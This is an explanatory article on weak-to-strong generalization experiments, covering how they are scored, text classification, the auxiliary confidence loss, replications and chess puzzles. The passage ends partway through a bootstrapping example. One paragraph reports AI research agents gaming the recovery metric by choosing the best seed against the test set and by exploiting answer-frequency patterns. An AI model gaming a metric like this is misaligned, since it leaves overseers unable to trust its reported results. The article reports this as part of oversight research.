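# How weak-to-strong results vary across classification, chess, reward modeling and reinforcement learning

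## How a weak-to-strong experiment works and is scored

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model trains on labels from a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. To test for this, researchers have a small language model label a set of examples, train a larger one on those labels, mistakes included, and then check the larger model's answers against the correct ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, was the first large study of this kind, and later work has largely kept its design.

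Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not readily follow instructions. They then finetune the base model, which means training it for a much shorter time to adapt it to a particular task. In the simplest form of finetuning, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give, and training makes that answer more likely.

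For assistants such as ChatGPT, many of these labels come from people who compare responses and mark the better one. That works as long as people can tell which response is better. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the study, describes the case that worries the field, in which a model writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code that even expert programmers could hardly follow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that models already generate vast amounts of code, and that overseeing smarter-than-human systems may soon no longer be a theoretical subject. People would still supply the labels for such a system, but they would be weaker than the system, and some of their labels would be wrong in ways they could not detect.

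Nobody can yet run that experiment directly, because it would require a model well beyond human ability and an independent way of knowing the right answers. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks where the researchers already knew the answers.

### The three training runs

The experiment starts from a dataset with correct labels, which the researchers divide into two training halves and a separate test set.

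In the first run, researchers finetune the small model on the correct labels for the first half of the examples. This finetuned model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the second half are the weak labels. The examples are split because a model can memorize the answers to those it trained on, and its labels for them would make it look far more competent than it is. Burns and colleagues also kept questions about the same passage in the same half to prevent leakage between the halves.

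In the second run, researchers finetune the large model on the second half of the data, using only the weak labels, to produce the strong student. Training with the ordinary loss, without doing anything about errors in the labels, is usually called naive finetuning.

The third run finetunes a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as "everything the strong model knows" about the task. All three models then answer the same test questions, and their answers are scored against the correct ones.

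A weak label can take two forms. Suppose an example asks whether a statement is true, and the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.55 to "true". A soft label passes on the number 0.55. A hard label passes on only the answer, "true", and looks identical to one the supervisor gave with 99% confidence. The standard loss for a two-way question is the cross-entropy

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ],

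where y is the weak label and p is the probability the student assigns to "true". For any given y, this loss is smallest when p equals y. So a student that minimized it perfectly, on every possible example, would reproduce the supervisor exactly, errors and all.

### Why a student can beat its own labels

Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited training data, naive finetuning should make the student imitate its weak supervisor perfectly, with no improvement over it. In practice, the student sees a modest number of examples, a few times at most, and what it learns from them depends on what it could already do.

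Suppose a small model labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and is right 80% of the time. A large model finetuned on those labels could follow the rule "the sentence is grammatical", which matches 80% of them, or "the small model would call this sentence grammatical", which matches all of them. The second rule fits better, but the large model has probably had no reason to learn it, whereas pretraining on good prose has given it something close to the first. A limited amount of finetuning can bring out that existing rule before the model learns the second. This is the core of the explanation that Burns and colleagues offer, in which the weak labels only need to elicit an ability that the large model already has from pretraining. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, puts the same idea in Bayesian terms. The labels are stronger evidence for the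 small model's quirks than for the truth, but the large model starts with a higher prior on the truth.

Later theoretical work has tried to determine how much of the effect comes from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat pretraining as essential. Building on earlier proofs that learning can fail from a random starting point, they show that a suitable pretrained start lets the student improve until it stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes a mechanism that does not require a pretrained start. Teacher and student are both linear regressions of the same kind, and the student trains on a finite number m of examples labeled by the teacher. The student's solution is therefore confined to an m-dimensional subspace of the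 parameter space, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly. This shows that a shortage of weak labels can by itself limit imitation, but linear regression is too different from a language model for the result to suggest that pretraining is dispensable in practice.

What the student fails to copy also matters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students and squared error. In the simplest version of their setting, the supervisor's prediction is the truth plus an error, and that error has two parts: one (e₁) that the student is able to represent and one (e₂) that it is not. Training on the weak labels passes on the first part and filters out the second. The student also has a floor, A, because some of the truth may lie beyond what it can represent. This gives

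supervisor's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's squared error = A + ‖e₁‖²

and the student wins exactly when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, while the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. An accuracy figure for the supervisor does not settle how well its student will do. Finetuning a whole language model is not linear, as Li and Cai acknowledge, so the equations are a guide to what to look for and not a way of predicting scores.

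### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's test score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1.

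PGR is less reliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling 74%, each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.25, so a student at 72% gets 0.5 and a student at 73% gets 0.75. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance, because on a test of 1,000 questions an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.35 of PGR in this example. Using the same questions for all three models cancels only part of this noise, and the two scores in the denominator are also noisy.

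The same magnification occurs in published results with wider gaps. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a text classification experiment in which the student's accuracy was 77.5% (±0.9 points) and the ceiling was 89.8%. The PGR was 0.421 (±0.042). The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling was roughly 21 points, so converting accuracy to PGR multiplied the uncertainty by nearly five.

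PGR can also fall below 0 or above 1. In one series of runs in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling 19.6% and an ordinary student 16.8%, for a PGR of 0.66. A student trained with a modified procedure scored 21.2%, for a PGR of about 1.2, so the "ceiling" was evidently not the best that the strong model could do. If the supervisor outscores the ceiling, the denominator turns negative and PGR loses its meaning, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out. EleutherAI dropped four datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores, which left no gap to recover. A few datasets with tiny gaps can also distort an average over many datasets. Burns and colleagues reported the median across their text tasks, which reduces this distortion.

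PGR is also hard to compare across supervisors, because changing the supervisor changes both the numerator and the denominator. With a ceiling of 90% accuracy, a student that reaches 75% with a 60% supervisor has a PGR of 0.5, while one that reaches 84% with an 80% supervisor has a PGR of 0.4, despite being nine points more accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and relies on test accuracy instead.

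PGR also depends on how well the researchers trained the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%, better training that raises the ceiling from 90% to 95% lowers PGR from 0.5 to 0.43, although the student has not changed. When Burns and colleagues gave some students an extra stage of training on task-related text, they gave the ceiling the same stage so that a gain unrelated to the weak labels would not inflate PGR. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second measure, which divides the error of a strong model trained on a small set of correct labels by the error of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below 1, training on the small set of correct labels would have been better.

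PGR also doesn't measure which errors remain. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, the student may have corrected 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and made no new ones. It could also have corrected 30 and got 15 others wrong that the supervisor had right. PGR is 0.5 in both cases, but the first student has kept 25 of its supervisor's errors and the second only 10, which matters to anyone worried about a model inheriting human blind spots. Agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is 85% for the first student and 55% for the second.

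A high PGR can come from something other than good use of the weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise PGR and caught them gaming the measure. Some trained many copies of a student from different random seeds and kept whichever did best on the test. On a set of math problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries, but a lucky seed or a pattern in a dataset can also inflate PGR in an honest experiment.

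### What the supervisor supplies in each kind of task

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share the same general architecture and pretraining data. The largest had around ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Phrases such as "GPT-2-level supervisor" in their paper refer to a model in this family with ability comparable to GPT-2's, not to the released GPT-2. Compute is the usual measure of the supervisor-student gap, the difference in capability between the two models.

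The simplest kind of task is to judge whether a statement is correct, such as a proposed answer to a science question. The weak supervisor labels each statement with a probability, and the student trains on these soft labels.

In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game up to some position and has to write out the best next move. The supervisor labels the position with the single move it rates most probable. This is a hard label, so it doesn't show how close the second most probable move was.

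In the third setting the model ranks two responses to the same request. A model that learns to do this is a reward model. It gives each response a number r, and the difference between two numbers becomes a probability that the second response is the better one:

P(second is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

If the first response scores 0.2 and the second 1.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that the second is preferred is about 0.73. The weak supervisor is a small reward model, and the student trains on its probabilities as soft labels. The correct labels are the human raters' choices.

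Developers want reward models mainly for reinforcement learning. In this setting, a model called the policy generates a response or action, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, over many rounds. A weak supervisor here supplies only scores, not answers. The policy produces the examples that the supervisor scores, so they change as the policy trains, whereas in the other three settings the researchers fix the examples in advance.

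Burns and colleagues found good recovery of the gap on text classification, mixed recovery on chess puzzles and poor recovery on reward modeling. They did not run the reinforcement learning step.

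## Text classification

Every task in the text classification experiments is framed as a yes/no question. Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets that researchers already used to test language models. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage, SciQ asks science questions, and PIQA asks how to do everyday physical tasks. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2 asks whether a comment about a film is favorable. Four of the datasets come from the ETHICS collection, which asks for moral judgments, such as whether an excuse for not doing something is valid.

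### Turning the datasets into yes/no questions

Some of these datasets are already binary, but many are multiple-choice. To make a multiple-choice question binary, Burns and colleagues paired it with each of its options and labeled each pair 1 if the option was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They then kept equal numbers of pairs labeled 1 and 0 for each question.

Suppose a question in the style of SciQ asks which gas plants take in during photosynthesis. The correct answer is carbon dioxide, and the wrong options are oxygen, nitrogen and helium. The public version of the code, which Burns and colleagues describe as close to the original but not identical, randomly picks either the correct answer or one of the three wrong ones, with even odds. If it picks the correct answer, the model's input is the text "Q: Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis? A: carbon dioxide", and the correct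 label is 1. If the text ended with "A: oxygen" instead, the label would be 0. The input contains only one of the four options, so the model can't reach the answer by elimination.

If one answer still made up more than 55% of a dataset, Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples with that answer until both answers were equally common. They balanced the test sets too, so guessing scores 50% on every dataset. This makes accuracies from different tasks easier to compare.

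The yes/no format also helps the student because, with only two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong weak label is right. On a task with hundreds of possible answers, the student can reject a wrong label and still choose another wrong answer.

To make a language model answer such questions, Burns and colleagues replaced its last layer, which normally scores every possible next word, with one that has two outputs, initialized with the old layer's weights for "0" and "1". The student then made two passes through the training data in batches of 32, with the supervisor's probabilities as soft labels. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking how well the student matched the weak labels on a separate validation set. This method needs no correct answers, so someone supervising a superhuman model could also use it. But training then tends to stop when the student best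 matches its supervisor, and the student may have been more accurate earlier.

Burns and colleagues chose their training settings using only the smaller models and eight of the datasets. GPT-4's results on the other 14 datasets are therefore a fairer test than if the researchers had tuned the settings to improve them.

### Results with naive finetuning

Burns and colleagues found that students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor, it typically recovered about half of the gap.

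PGR unsurprisingly rose with the size of the supervisor, but it also rose with the size of the student. A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, so it must gain more accuracy to reach the same PGR. On these text tasks the larger students gained more than that, so a wider gap between student and supervisor did not by itself make the weak labels less useful.

These figures are medians, and results on single datasets can be far from them. Burns and colleagues plotted all 22 datasets separately but replaced their names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see the spread but not which tasks caused it. On some datasets, larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

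Labels can also be too poor to help. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tested QuaRTz, one of the 22 datasets, whose questions are about how one quantity affects another. The supervisor was a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and the students had from 160 million to 2.8 billion. With ordinary training on a random split of the data, all the students scored 50% to 51%, about chance. Combining several weak supervisors raised this only to 51% to 53%. These are single runs, and even the largest student is small by the standards of Burns and colleagues, so the result may reflect weak students as much as weak labels. Either way, positive PGR on a typical dataset doesn't guarantee useful accuracy on a particular one.

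### The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning trains the student to match every weak label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the weak labels' influence on examples where the student was already confident in its answer. Their auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on both the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer.

For each example x, the student gives a probability f(x) that the answer is "true", and the supervisor has given a probability f_w(x). The training procedure first turns the student's probability into a definite answer. This hardened answer, written f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

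L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x)),

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, this is the same as training on a single blended label:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

At the start of training α is 0, so the student learns only from the supervisor. Over the first 20% of training, α rises steadily to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

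To see the effect, take the example that pairs the photosynthesis question with "carbon dioxide". Suppose the supervisor gives it a probability of only 0.3, so the weak label leans the wrong way, while the student gives it 0.9. In naive finetuning the target is 0.3. The push that cross-entropy exerts on the student's score (its log-odds) is the difference between prediction and target, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in the direction of "false". With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the student's hardened answer is 1, provided that 0.9 is above the threshold. The target becomes

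0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825,

and the push shrinks to 0.9 − 0.825 = 0.075, an eighth of what it was. The student still moves slightly toward its supervisor, but it keeps its answer.

At α = 0.75, the target favors the student's answer whatever the weak label is. Even if the supervisor had given "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0, its target would still be 0.75. So once α reaches its final value, a weak label can no longer directly reverse a large student's answer on that same example. The weak labels have most of their influence early in training, when the student learns from them what the task is. Later training mostly reinforces the answers the student has already settled on.

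The calculation is the same when the student is wrong. If the example had ended in "oxygen" and the two models had given the same probabilities, the supervisor would have been right, and the loss would have preserved the student's mistake. On a yes/no question, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so the student is right in most disagreements if and only if it is already more accurate than the supervisor. The method should therefore work best where a large student becomes more accurate than a poor supervisor early in training, and it could do harm where the student is only slightly more accurate or no more accurate.

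#### The threshold and the class balance

The second term of the loss rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. If the threshold were fixed at 0.5, a student could satisfy this term perfectly by answering "true" to everything with complete confidence. Burns and colleagues therefore set the threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the examples fell above it.

Suppose a student gives 24 of the 32 examples in a batch a probability above 0.5. A fixed threshold would harden all 24 to "true", although in a balanced dataset only about 16 should be. The adaptive threshold hardens the 16 highest probabilities to "true" and the rest to "false", including eight that were above 0.5. The hardened labels therefore depend on how the student ranks the examples, and the student can no longer keep the loss low by giving every example the same answer.

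This works because the researchers balanced the datasets. If only 10% of the examples were true, a threshold at the halfway point would harden half the batch to "true", and 40% of the batch would get a wrong target even if the student ranked every example perfectly. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced data the share should come from the weak model's predictions, and their public code does this. If the weak labels in a batch average 0.3, the top 30% of the student's predictions harden to "true". A supervisor that labels too many examples "true" would then pass that bias on to the threshold.

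The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped considerably in a few cases. In tests of related confidence losses, Burns and colleagues also got negative results when the classes were very uneven or when they left out the balancing step. They consider the mechanism practical only for tasks with few possible answers. That excludes most of what people ask of a language model. The mechanism is also awkward for some yes/no tasks, such as detecting dangerous code, because dangerous code is presumably rare and nobody would know in advance exactly how rare.

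#### How much the confidence loss helped

This loss improved results most when the supervisor was smallest and the student largest, raising the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With it, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on the text tasks. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also had little effect or lowered accuracy when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, and on datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. Both exceptions are consistent with the loss encouraging the student to keep its own answers. A student only slightly more capable than its supervisor gains little from this, and a large student's own answers are less reliable on tasks with inverse scaling.

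The confidence loss worked best of the roughly ten ideas that Burns and colleagues tried. Two simpler losses that pushed the student's probability away from 0.5 generally did worse. Another loss, which multiplied the two models' probabilities to form the target, helped on two datasets, but less than the confidence loss did. The researchers also had the student rephrase each question and trained it to answer both versions alike, which brought no improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels did not help either, and neither did limiting how far training could change the student's weights. They did not tune all of these methods carefully, so some may work better than the early results suggest. Most of the datasets and the largest model were not used in tuning, which makes it less likely that the confidence loss came out best of the ten by luck.

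### Keeping only the confident labels

A simpler way to deal with bad labels is to throw them away. Burns and colleagues found that the supervisor's probabilities were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels given with 90% confidence were correct. They trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident.

Filtering the weak labels helped only when they were very bad, for instance 60% accurate. It stopped helping once their accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Filtering leaves cleaner labels but far fewer of them, and a strong student can already ignore many of the errors in a full set.

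The examples on which a small model is confident also tend to be easy ones. Burns and colleagues separately tested how training on easy examples affects accuracy when every label is correct. They rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that, along with every larger model, classified it correctly. They then trained on sets of equal size with different difficulty limits. Accuracy generally rose as they admitted harder examples, so easy examples were worse training data even with perfect labels, though large models often still did well with them. When the researchers had GPT-4 rank the examples by difficulty instead, students trained on the easiest 30% generalized very well to the rest. How much filtering hurts accuracy therefore depends on which examples the filter keeps, and a weak supervisor's confidence may be a cruder way to choose them than GPT-4's ranking.

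*Trust Functions* (2026) replaces the fixed cutoff with a second network, trained on a separate labeled set to predict which weak labels are reliable. The method is not limited to yes/no questions, and it is compared with a version that selects labels by confidence. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor, students of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters recovered 79% to 91% of the gap when they trained on labels selected this way. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor, a 7-billion-parameter student recovered 47% and a 13-billion-parameter student recovered 18%. The same selection rule can evidently recover very different shares of the gap in different model families.

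### EleutherAI's replication

The original experiments used private OpenAI models, so outsiders could not rerun them exactly. EleutherAI repeated the text tasks with open models, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. Because these models came from different companies, while the original supervisor and student were pretrained on the same data, a positive result would be harder to attribute to a shared origin.

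EleutherAI used the 22 datasets, split SciQ into versions with and without the supporting passage, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. It dropped four (OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets) for lack of a gap between weak and strong models, since all the models scored above 0.999 on them. That score is suspiciously high for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA's science questions, and something in the formatted examples may have revealed the answer.

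PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets. It was calculated from ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. These PGRs are not directly comparable to OpenAI's accuracy-based figures, because a student can rank examples well and still have its yes/no cutoff in the wrong place. EleutherAI's default training included the confidence loss, with α = 0.5, so its basic result is not purely a test of naive finetuning.

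EleutherAI then compared the confidence loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. If both losses were equally likely to win on each dataset, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. The tests that EleutherAI ran, which also account for the size of the differences, gave weaker evidence. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = .079. The confidence loss must have done enough worse on the other five datasets to offset many of its gains. The datasets are also not fully independent, since two of them are versions of SciQ.

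EleutherAI's result is consistent with the jump from 25% to 80% in OpenAI's study. Assuming that pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, EleutherAI estimated that its models would fall in a region of OpenAI's chart where the confidence loss had also made little difference. Under that assumption, a student with 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor has about 256 times the compute, while the widest gap in OpenAI's experiments was a factor of around ten million.

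EleutherAI's other attempts to improve on the basic method mostly failed:

- It had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- It tried the confidence loss without hardening the student's answers, and a separate version that trained only on examples about which the student was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.
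- It fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the student's internal activations. As predictors in their own right they did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets.
- It used such probes to find the 10% of weak labels that looked most suspicious and dropped them, or replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both did poorly compared with leaving the labels alone.

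EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. If so, the remaining shortfall from the strong ceiling would come from what the ceiling model learned from its correct labels, and better elicitation would not close it. But OpenAI's results give reason for caution, because the confidence loss also had little effect there at moderate gaps between the weak and strong models, yet at the widest gap it recovered much that naive finetuning had missed. EleutherAI also notes that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

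### Later models and unfamiliar data

In all these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it trained on. People supervising a more capable system might not have that advantage. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained the supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another. In one set of tests, the models judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the supervisor labeled reviews by people whose writing it had not trained on. In another, the supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions and labeled American ones.

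The table lists accuracy for the supervisor, the naively finetuned student and the ceiling, followed by PGR for naive finetuning and for the confidence loss. Each figure is an average of three runs. "Familiar" means there was no shift.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, familiar | Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 31% | 17% |
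| Reviews, familiar | Qwen2.5 0.5B → 7B | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 53% | 27% |
| Reviews, shifted | Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Reviews, shifted | Qwen2.5 0.5B → 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% | 18% |
| Reviews, shifted | Qwen2.5 0.5B → 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical, shifted | Qwen2.5 0.5B → Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 18% | 31% |
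| Medical, shifted | Qwen2.5 0.5B → Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 18% | 17% |

Naive finetuning gave a positive PGR in every row, so the basic result holds for newer models and different data. But the gains were small, with the student beating its supervisor by less than one percentage point in four of the seven rows. In the medical row, the supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter student and the student's ceiling all scored about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so that row provides very little evidence.

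On the reviews, PGR fell when the data shifted, from 31% to 11% for the Llama pair and from 53% to 30% for the Qwen pair. Part of the fall comes from how PGR is calculated. The Qwen student gained more accuracy over its supervisor on the shifted data (1.4 points against 0.9), but the gap to the ceiling grew from under 2 points to more than 4. The shifted tests also had more training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues found that naive finetuning for image classification produced students that were worse than their supervisors.

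The confidence loss did worse than naive finetuning in six of the seven rows, all except the medical row, where all results were close to chance. OpenAI and EleutherAI found the same when the gap between the weak and strong models was modest, so the loss is hard to recommend as a default.

Jeon and colleagues had more success with a method called RAVEN, which uses three supervisors that differ only in their random seed. The student's target is a weighted average of their three predictions. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and the student, while the supervisors stay fixed. As with the confidence loss, this could reinforce the untrained student's initial guesses, here by putting all the weight on whichever supervisor shares them. RAVEN therefore starts by training with equal weights and only on examples where all three supervisors agree.

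On the shifted reviews, RAVEN raised PGR over naive finetuning from 11% to 75% for the Llama pair and from 30% to 86% for the smaller Qwen pair, but only from 50% to 54% for the 14-billion-parameter student. In accuracy, the largest gain was about 2.5 points. A plain average of the three supervisors did slightly worse than a single supervisor in all three cases, so RAVEN's gain came from how it combined the supervisors, not from having more of them. Jeon and colleagues' own implementation of a Bayesian method for combining several supervisors left the student below its supervisors in all seven rows of the table.

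These open models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and none of the replications tested a gap between supervisor and student close to the widest one OpenAI tested. The largest gap in the table is a student with 140 times as many parameters as its supervisor, or roughly 20,000 times the compute by EleutherAI's rule of thumb. The confidence loss and naive finetuning gave almost the same PGR for that pair, but the supervisor's accuracy was close to chance, so the result is weak evidence about how the loss would perform with a better supervisor. The evidence for the rise from 25% to nearly 80% still comes only from OpenAI's own models.

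## Chess puzzles

In the chess puzzles, the student has to produce the best move in a position, whereas in the text tasks it only had to judge an answer. Burns and colleagues used puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. The model gets only the list of moves so far, with no picture or description of the board.

One of the easier puzzles lists 43 moves, and the correct continuation is "Qxc1+". In this notation, Q is the queen, x is a capture, c1 is a square, and + is a check, an attack on the king. White has just attacked Black's queen with a rook. Taking that rook with the queen is better than the natural reply, moving the queen to safety. If White's bishop then takes the queen, it opens a line for Black's remaining rook, which gives checkmate. To find this move, the model has to work out from the move list where the pieces are, then either look ahead or recognize a familiar pattern.

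This puzzle has an Elo rating of 695. Elo is a system for rating chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Lichess treats an attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, so puzzles get ratings too. By the standard Elo formula,

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating) / 400)).

A player with the same rating as a puzzle solves it half the time. A player rated 1500 should solve a puzzle rated 695 about 99% of the time, but one rated 2253, which Burns and colleagues give as a hard example, only about 1% of the time. These ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for a language model because they reflect what people find hard. They also cover the whole solution, which can run to several moves, while the model only has to write the first.

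### The training runs

The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and then assigned hard labels to another 50,000 for the student. The test set contained a further 5,000 puzzles, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the move in the dataset.

All chess models made five passes through their training data without early stopping, compared with two passes on the text tasks. The longer training gave students more opportunity to learn their supervisor's mistakes, so differences between the chess and text results may not come from the tasks themselves.

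The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family also included chess games in the same notation as the puzzles, all between players rated 1800 or higher. These games record the moves people played, which are often not the best ones, but they gave a large model many examples to learn from.

### Results with naive finetuning

When the supervisor was one of the smallest models, PGR was close to zero, and larger students were hardly more accurate than small ones. PGR was much higher with larger supervisors, exceeding 40% in some cases where the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of what happened on the text tasks.

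Larger students have higher ceilings, so PGR can fall even if they solve just as many puzzles. This seems to explain much of the fall in the chess results, where accuracy stayed fairly flat while the ceiling rose. Burns and colleagues add that some accuracy curves may even decline for the largest students.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less often, as they did on the text tasks. But a chess position often has 30 or more legal moves, so rejecting the supervisor's bad move doesn't guarantee a good one the way rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question does. This may partly explain why larger students benefited little from disagreeing more. The confidence loss isn't practical with so many possible answers.

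*Trust Functions* reports a different pattern in a later test of open models on Lichess puzzles. The table gives the accuracy of the supervisor, the naively finetuned student and the ceiling, and the resulting PGR.

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 35% |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |
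| Qwen3 0.6B → 1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |

PGR shows no steady decline with student size in either family. The largest student here has about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, or roughly 500 times the compute by EleutherAI's rule of thumb. OpenAI's widest gaps were far larger, so these results don't contradict the poor recovery that Burns and colleagues found across large gaps. The Qwen3 ceilings are also low, which makes a high PGR easier to reach. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 39.9% of the puzzles after training on correct answers, while OLMo2 models of similar or smaller size solved more than half.

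Scoring against a single official answer also counts some good chess moves as label errors. *Trust Functions* used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to examine moves that its filter had kept although the dataset marked them wrong. Many of these were at least as good as the official answer.

### Comparison with a prompted model

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it does not measure whether the student would have done better without weak labels. Burns and colleagues tested this with a zero-shot baseline, in which they gave each model the move list without finetuning it and took its continuation as the answer. The baseline rose with model size and was fairly high because the pretraining data included chess games.

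Some large students with much weaker supervisors scored below this baseline. Finetuning on weak labels made them worse at the puzzles, though they may still have beaten their supervisors. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the prompted strong model 45%, the student 40% and the ceiling 80%. PGR is then (40 − 20) / (80 − 20), or about 0.33, which looks like a moderate success even though the student scores five percentage points lower than the prompted strong model.

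Weak labels can cause this kind of loss only if the model can already do the task. In the *Trust Functions* evaluation, no model solved a single puzzle before finetuning, so this loss could not occur. After training on 500 correctly labeled puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still scored 0% and the 4-billion-parameter model about 0.01%. With 10,000, they reached 19% and 28%. Finetuning evidently taught these models much of what they needed, which might include the answer format as well as chess. OpenAI's large models had much less to learn. The high PGRs for Qwen3 are therefore weak evidence on whether weak labels can bring out or damage an ability that a model already has.

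### Bootstrapping

Because chess students did well across small gaps and badly across large ones, Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones, a method called bootstrapping. The original supervisor labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model. That model labeled puzzles for a still larger one, which labeled puzzles for the final student. Each chain had two intermediate models, and each of the three rounds of training used a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

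Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the ceilings for the next three model sizes are 35%, 50% and 65%. If PGR is only 0.1 across the whole gap, the largest model reaches 20 + 0.1 × 45 = 24.5% when it trains directly on the supervisor's labels. If PGR is 0.4 for each small step, the chain gives

first student: 20 + 0.4 × (35 − 20) = 26%

second student: 26 + 0.4 × (50 − 26) = 35.6%

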